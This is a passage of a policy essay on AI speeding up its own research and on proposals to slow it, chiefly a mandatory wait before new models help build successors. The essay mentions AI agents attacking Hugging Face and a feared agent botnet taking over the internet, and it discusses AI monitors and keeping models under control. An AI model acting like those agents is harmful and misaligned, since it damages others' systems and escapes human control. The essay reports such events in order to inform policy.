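The total has to exceed 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. After efficiency has risen by 1%, researchers must make discoveries 1% faster just to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

For example, if a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and c is 0.6, the total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.78. Each 1% gain then speeds up discovery by only 0.78%, and growth gradually slows unless the company adds resources. If b rises to 1.2 because AI becomes more useful in research, the total is 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.02, and growth speeds up on its own. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that a alone is well below 1.

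Little would visibly change when the total passed 1. At 1.02, a doubling of efficiency would raise its growth rate by only about 1.4%. Rapid progress doesn't prove that the loop is self-sustaining, because it could also come from the resources companies have been adding very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

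A self-sustaining acceleration would shorten the doubling time, d in the lag formula, while lawmakers were still at work. If the first doubling took 7 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, a capability would grow about 16-fold in 24 months instead of 11-fold. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into 70 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind, though in practice it would reach some physical limit first.

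### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues then try to put real numbers into the condition. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. They rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

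For the return to research, they assume that efficiency and research effort both grow about threefold a year, which gives a ratio of 1. For the last term, they use the finding that the index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows about 2.7-fold. The remaining term, the gain in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its AI research more productive by more than about 15%.

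The evidence suggests an effect smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

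This calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They have almost no direct evidence on how capability affects research effort, and they think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely too high. People's work is also only one part of research, so making people more productive raises total output by less. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect has probably been rising. The model's other inputs are also uncertain. Its estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, and other estimates run as high as tenfold a year.

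AI's improvement of AI could also stall. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total computing falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the whole process is slightly less than twice as efficient, and further work on that stage can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect such spurts because AI will be better at some parts of research than others, especially those where it is easy to check whether a change worked. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in very large training runs, so a shortage of chips could hold back progress even if AI produced plenty of good ideas.

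### Measurements inside the companies

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to its products and systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since more code is not necessarily better code. In September it estimated that its Claude models, under human supervision, had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models.

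Cunningham and colleagues cite another Anthropic comparison, this one of decisions about how to proceed in AI research. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth is less impressive than it sounds because the share must have started below 1%. It also measures how much computing OpenAI used for AI coding rather than how much the AI helped.

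Employees' own estimates are higher still. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using its most capable unreleased model estimate they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they reported a few months earlier with a model called Mythos 5. If accurate, that would meet the 15% condition as long as the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR (2026) also concluded in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

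The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, including those of unreleased models, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

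*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies a rise of only about 20% without AI's help. Lorica cautions that the measured acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

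Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. He argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This concern is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish himself said.

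A doubled pace does not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI could double the speed of research once and then speed it up no further, and because Anthropic has kept adding computing power. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The public evidence covers only about a year of faster growth, which is too short to tell whether it will compound.

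Even if the acceleration does not compound, a pace that stays doubled would still square the growth in capability during a legislative delay.

### The objection that adoption is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because after a method is invented, developers have to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations have to rearrange their work. Electricity took nearly forty years after the first central power station to clearly raise productivity, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since users there demand evidence that a system is reliable. In their view, AI research could speed up enormously without giving institutions much less time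 to adapt.

Business surveys support them so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4% over the next three.

Forecasts provide less evidence of slow adoption than they seem to. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but full automation of labor only by 2116. Their report, published by the research organization RAND and drafted mainly by language models, explains that full automation also requires economic deployment. But respondents to the survey, conducted in 2023, were told in both cases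 to consider whether automation would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The two questions asked about nearly the same thing, so the 69-year gap between the answers is better evidence of the effect of wording than of the speed of adoption.

Spending on AI, however, suggests that adoption is speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. His figures leave out Google's Gemini, and a firm can spend a lot on AI without getting much from it. Even so, executives' reports of no effect over the past three years may not be a good guide to the next three.

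The bigger problem with the objection is that some dangers do not depend on adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training finishes, and only a few such companies are needed for AI to keep improving AI. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers. Slow adoption probably gives regulators time to deal with AI in hospitals or banks, where the harm would come mostly from ordinary use, but it gives them little time to deal with what happens inside AI companies.

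### The objection that the gains are narrow

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks whose answers a computer can check, but most jobs are not like that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than tests of isolated tasks imply. He also found that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in real use grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts had predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. His findings and METR's could both be correct, because they describe different companies and kinds of work.

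Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining improvement includes only the narrow abilities, so AI could keep getting better at making training more efficient while barely improving as a doctor or a manager, especially if those jobs require data that nobody has collected. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it in software, mathematics and games.

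If AI speeds up progress only in narrow areas such as software, society is less likely to lose its general ability to keep up. But breaking into computers is also software work, and an agent can easily check whether it has succeeded, so a narrow acceleration would be expected to improve this skill. Regulators of medicine or transport could then have almost as much time as before, while those responsible for computer security had far less. Narrow progress may also spread. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to do well on tests might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost any task.

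### Whether AI could speed up adaptation

If AI shortens L as much as it shortens d, the gap does not widen. Much of the work of making a technology safe is reading, calculating and writing, which AI does well. But other parts depend on people agreeing, or on waiting for something to happen.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the hazard | Reading logs and accident reports around the clock | Getting someone in charge to act on an alarm |
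| Find the cause | Searching records, running simulations | Physical tests, interviews with witnesses |
| Design a rule | Comparing options, drafting, looking for loopholes | Choosing which risks to accept and who pays |
| Adopt it | Sorting public comments | Notice periods, hearings, votes, lawsuits |
| Put it into practice | Checking software for compliance | Replacing equipment, training inspectors |
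| Measure the result | Analyzing the data | Waiting until there are enough data |

Suppose a rule takes 24 months, with 12 for research and drafting and 12 for hearings, notice and votes. A capability that doubles every 7 months grows about 11-fold in that time. If AI cuts research and drafting to one month, the rule takes 13 months. Even if AI also shortens the doubling time to 4 months, the capability then grows about 9.5-fold before the rule takes effect, so the faster drafting more than offsets the faster progress. But if the capability doubles every 2 months, it grows about 91-fold. Even if research and drafting took no time, it would grow 64-fold during the other 12 months.

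A legislature could cut some of those 12 months by shortening a notice period or giving an agency emergency powers. But people affected by a rule need time to learn about it and object, and a government that skips this step will make more mistakes and may lose the public's consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help considerably, but they think human brains and institutional calendars would still limit good decisions. They also argue that some choices will come up before the advisers are good enough to help. They recommend building the tools now and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use AI.

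Faster analysis would have helped in some of the historical cases more than in others. The Franklin Institute spent about six years on its boiler research, and modern simulations might have reduced that to months. Software could have calculated how much stock the portfolio insurers would have to sell in 1987 if it had full reports of everyone's trades. But officials already had a workable rule for offshore drilling and declined to adopt it, so a lack of analysis was not the problem there. AI might make such refusals harder by producing clearer evidence of a danger, or easier by helping an industry produce objections with less effort than an agency needs to answer them. There is little reason to assume the side favoring safety would benefit more.

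Software that uses AI to monitor other AI, like OpenAI's, can match the speed of an attack, which no inspector could. But someone has to test the monitor too, and if testing takes months, the monitor may be out of date by the time people have reason to trust it.

Society can also slow the technology down, and not only through legislation. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, projects worth $85 billion had failed this way. Since AI progress has depended on growing amounts of computing, enough cancellations could lengthen d. But cancellations are a crude way to slow AI, because a town that rejects a data center cannot control what a company does with the computers it already has.

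A more promising approach is to deliberate early so that the response can be quick. Circuit breakers on stock exchanges took a year to agree on but need no further debate when prices fall. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if very capable AI systems arrive in the late 2020s, and they propose that governments agree beforehand on triggers for reassessing their plans. One of their examples is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Proposals to require a delay before new models help build their successors would also settle part of the response in advance.

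Anthropic's safety policy includes a trigger of this kind. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when overall progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and this is plausibly because AI is doing the research. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

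The company reported in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this point. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Around the same time, Anthropic said in the filing for its public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the company has already met it. Stock index figures are public, so there is no dispute about whether an index has fallen 7%. A government that wanted a similar trigger for AI research would have to decide beforehand who takes the measurements, what they are allowed to see, and what the company must do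 while the experts disagree.

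## The proposal to make new models wait before they help build their successors

Most remedies for slow regulation try to make institutions faster. Marchant and colleagues thought societies were highly unlikely to slow a technology that had economic or military value. AI has both, but in 2026 several people who build it began to argue for slowing it down. On November 30 Dario Amodei proposed a law that would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

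### From faster laws to slower AI

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced AI. According to Scientific American, the company loosely compared such a slowdown or pause to arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It thought a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions.

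At the time, Amodei was mainly asking legislators to hurry. Then OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development (The Business Times, *Gambling with our lives*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards.

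Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because the July attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

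The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, democratic governments and companies would coordinate on the pace of progress, and the United States would try to reach an understanding with China. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to that step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general idea. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping and that companies need not wait for legislation. He also said OpenAI now wrote "safety cases" before major training runs. Britain requires offshore operators to submit documents of the same name, but OpenAI does not need a regulator to accept its safety cases.

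### What Amodei wants in the law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for companies at the frontier. He accepts that AI will assist with AI research, but wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. The Spanish-language site Diario TI gives the main terms of the waiting period:

- For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to advance its next frontier models.
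- A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- The company could use the new model for safety work immediately.

Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which keep a chain reaction from running away.

The rest of the law would give officials ways to use the waiting period. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine it. Officials could block its training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors do in banks. An agency would also set capability thresholds, and a company could train or deploy a model beyond a threshold only with matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power but proposes no values for them. Because his plan covers internal use, it would apply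 to models like the one that did most of the damage in July. The EU's rules and the Kill Switch bill might not cover such models.

Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version of the proposal. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait, and that he thinks even a short one keeps a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

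The company also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, began moving more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. But smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he admitted these projects will make up some of the lost time. He calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them.

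### How much a wait would slow progress

If each model must wait w days before helping with the next, a chain of models that improve one another can have at most 365/w links a year. That is about 26 links with a 14-day wait, 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90. A company also needs time to build each model. If that takes t days after the wait ends, the number of links is:

365 / (w + t)

| Days to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
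|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait cuts the number of successive models that can be built in a given period by 43% if each takes 120 days to build, and by 90% if each takes 10 days. The rule therefore becomes stricter as AI takes over more of the work and build times shorten, and lawmakers don't have to predict when that will happen.

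A wait would also mean that the technology advances less while lawmakers write a law. Suppose a capability doubles with each generation of models, and a generation takes 4 months. The capability would grow 64-fold while a legislature spent 24 months on a law. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to about 7 months and reduce the growth to 11-fold. With Anthropic's 14 days, the growth would still be about 42-fold.

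These figures exaggerate the effect because they assume that all work on the next model stops during the wait, when people and older models could keep working on it. The wait also does not limit how much better each generation is. With four generations a year, capability grows by 46% if each model is 10% more capable than the last, and 16-fold if each is twice as capable. A company limited to fewer generations would have a reason to put more improvements into each one.

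### What institutions could do in 90 days

Outside experts could use a 90-day wait to study a model. METR took 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An assessment of that length would fit within 90 days but not 60, and 14 days would be much too short.

Safety researchers might achieve more during the wait, since they could use the new model. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers over a similar 5 to 7 days. At that rate, 90 days would allow at least a dozen such projects in a row. But this was a single problem, and the company was testing its own models. The exemption for safety work could also become a loophole. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make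 it safer but can also make it a better researcher.

No government in the historical cases wrote a new rule in 90 days. Drilling regulators took almost six months after Macondo, the stock exchanges took a year to adopt circuit breakers, and Congress took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act. An agency would therefore need its tests and its authority to block a model in place before the wait began.

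Officials would also have to be willing to use that authority. The FAA's analysts warned it within 90 days of the first 737 MAX crash, and it still let the plane keep flying. Under a mandatory wait, officials would not have to act first to keep a company from using the model for capability research while they decided. But once the wait ended, the company could proceed unless the agency intervened. Amodei's capability thresholds could be stricter if, as under Britain's offshore rules, a company had to prove that its safeguards were good enough.

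### Measuring capability, and OpenAI's alternative

A law would have to define "significantly more capable". If officials compared each model with the company's previous one, a developer could release many small improvements that never triggered the wait. If they compared it with the best model on the market, companies that were behind could skip the wait until they caught up. Capability scores are also uncertain, and estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on how analysts treated those scores.

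OpenAI proposed its own measure a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first test would focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. Altman and Brockman think limits are necessary even for an AI that shares human values, because people might lose control of something they can no longer understand.

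They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Unlike an exam score, perplexity has no maximum that models quickly reach, and Amodei welcomed it as a step toward a common measure.

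Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become far better at research without its perplexity changing. The EU's computing threshold has much the same weakness. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal software that outsiders cannot check.

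OpenAI's plan depends on companies agreeing to standards, but it does not name anyone to verify that they comply or set a penalty if they don't. When OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", it did not know whether its rivals followed similar standards. The plan could start sooner than a law, but a company that broke its promise would face little more than criticism.

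### Rivals who don't wait

Anthropic's delay does not bind anyone else. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Biologists paused voluntarily in 1974, but they had hardly any commercial products at stake. The leading AI companies have customers and investors, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share sale eleven days before Amodei's second essay. This is a good argument for a law that would make every American company wait.

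An American law would not make Chinese companies wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed every American generation by the full 90 days, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. He would therefore combine the wait with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who otherwise criticizes much of the plan, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly because a country that catches up may not be able to advance much further by itself.

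Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing American models. If so, faster American progress also speeds up China's, and a company that uses a delay to improve its security may protect more of its lead than it loses, provided the new security works. Even then, a wait that only one country observes would be hard to sustain over many generations of models.

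### Who would write and enforce the rules

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would entrench its position. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that the outside auditors would come from a network of people with financial and personal ties to the company. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens over years and mostly in private, whereas people are debating AI in public and are wary of the industry.

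The critics' best evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which leaked in October. The draft would have overridden state laws, but in November Amodei wrote that federal rules should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. One of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, says the company lobbies for minimal oversight whatever the essays propose. But the waiting period would restrict Anthropic's own most capable models, and METR's November review was less favorable to Anthropic than the company's own assessment.

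Evaluators embedded in a company could check whether employees were observing the waiting period, since outsiders can't easily tell what the company is using a model for. Mowshowitz says companies have not given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits and risk reports would accomplish much unless someone could reject a bad one.

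The regulator could also make mistakes. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. An agency could extend a wait for political reasons, or because no official wanted to be responsible for ending it, and this would hold back medical research that depended on better models. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to justify each extension and letting companies appeal to a court. An ordinary 90-day wait would harm the public less than a ban on release, since the company could still sell the model if it had passed the other tests. The historical cases are mostly famous disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often regulators are too strict.

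### Whether 90 days is long enough

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the waits are far too short. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop instead of slowing down slightly. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that Claude is six generations away from the capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, about the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September would be useful. But if only two generations remained, even the legal wait would add no more than six months unless the agency extended it.

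Others would forbid such systems altogether. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. It would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research, so unlike a waiting period, it would limit how much a single generation of models could gain. The two countries would also have to verify each other's compliance, and so far they have agreed only to an incident channel and further talks.

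Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons include AI's benefits and the risk that authoritarian states would build the technology first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei has not explained how the company would know it had reached that point.

### Prospects in Congress

Americans seem to support some form of slowdown. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development, and 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly while 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. These answers don't show that voters would support a particular waiting period, especially if they heard that China would not observe it.

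President Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules for AI. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress. If all of them voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks that less contested measures have a better chance, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones. He also suggests adding AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass anyway.
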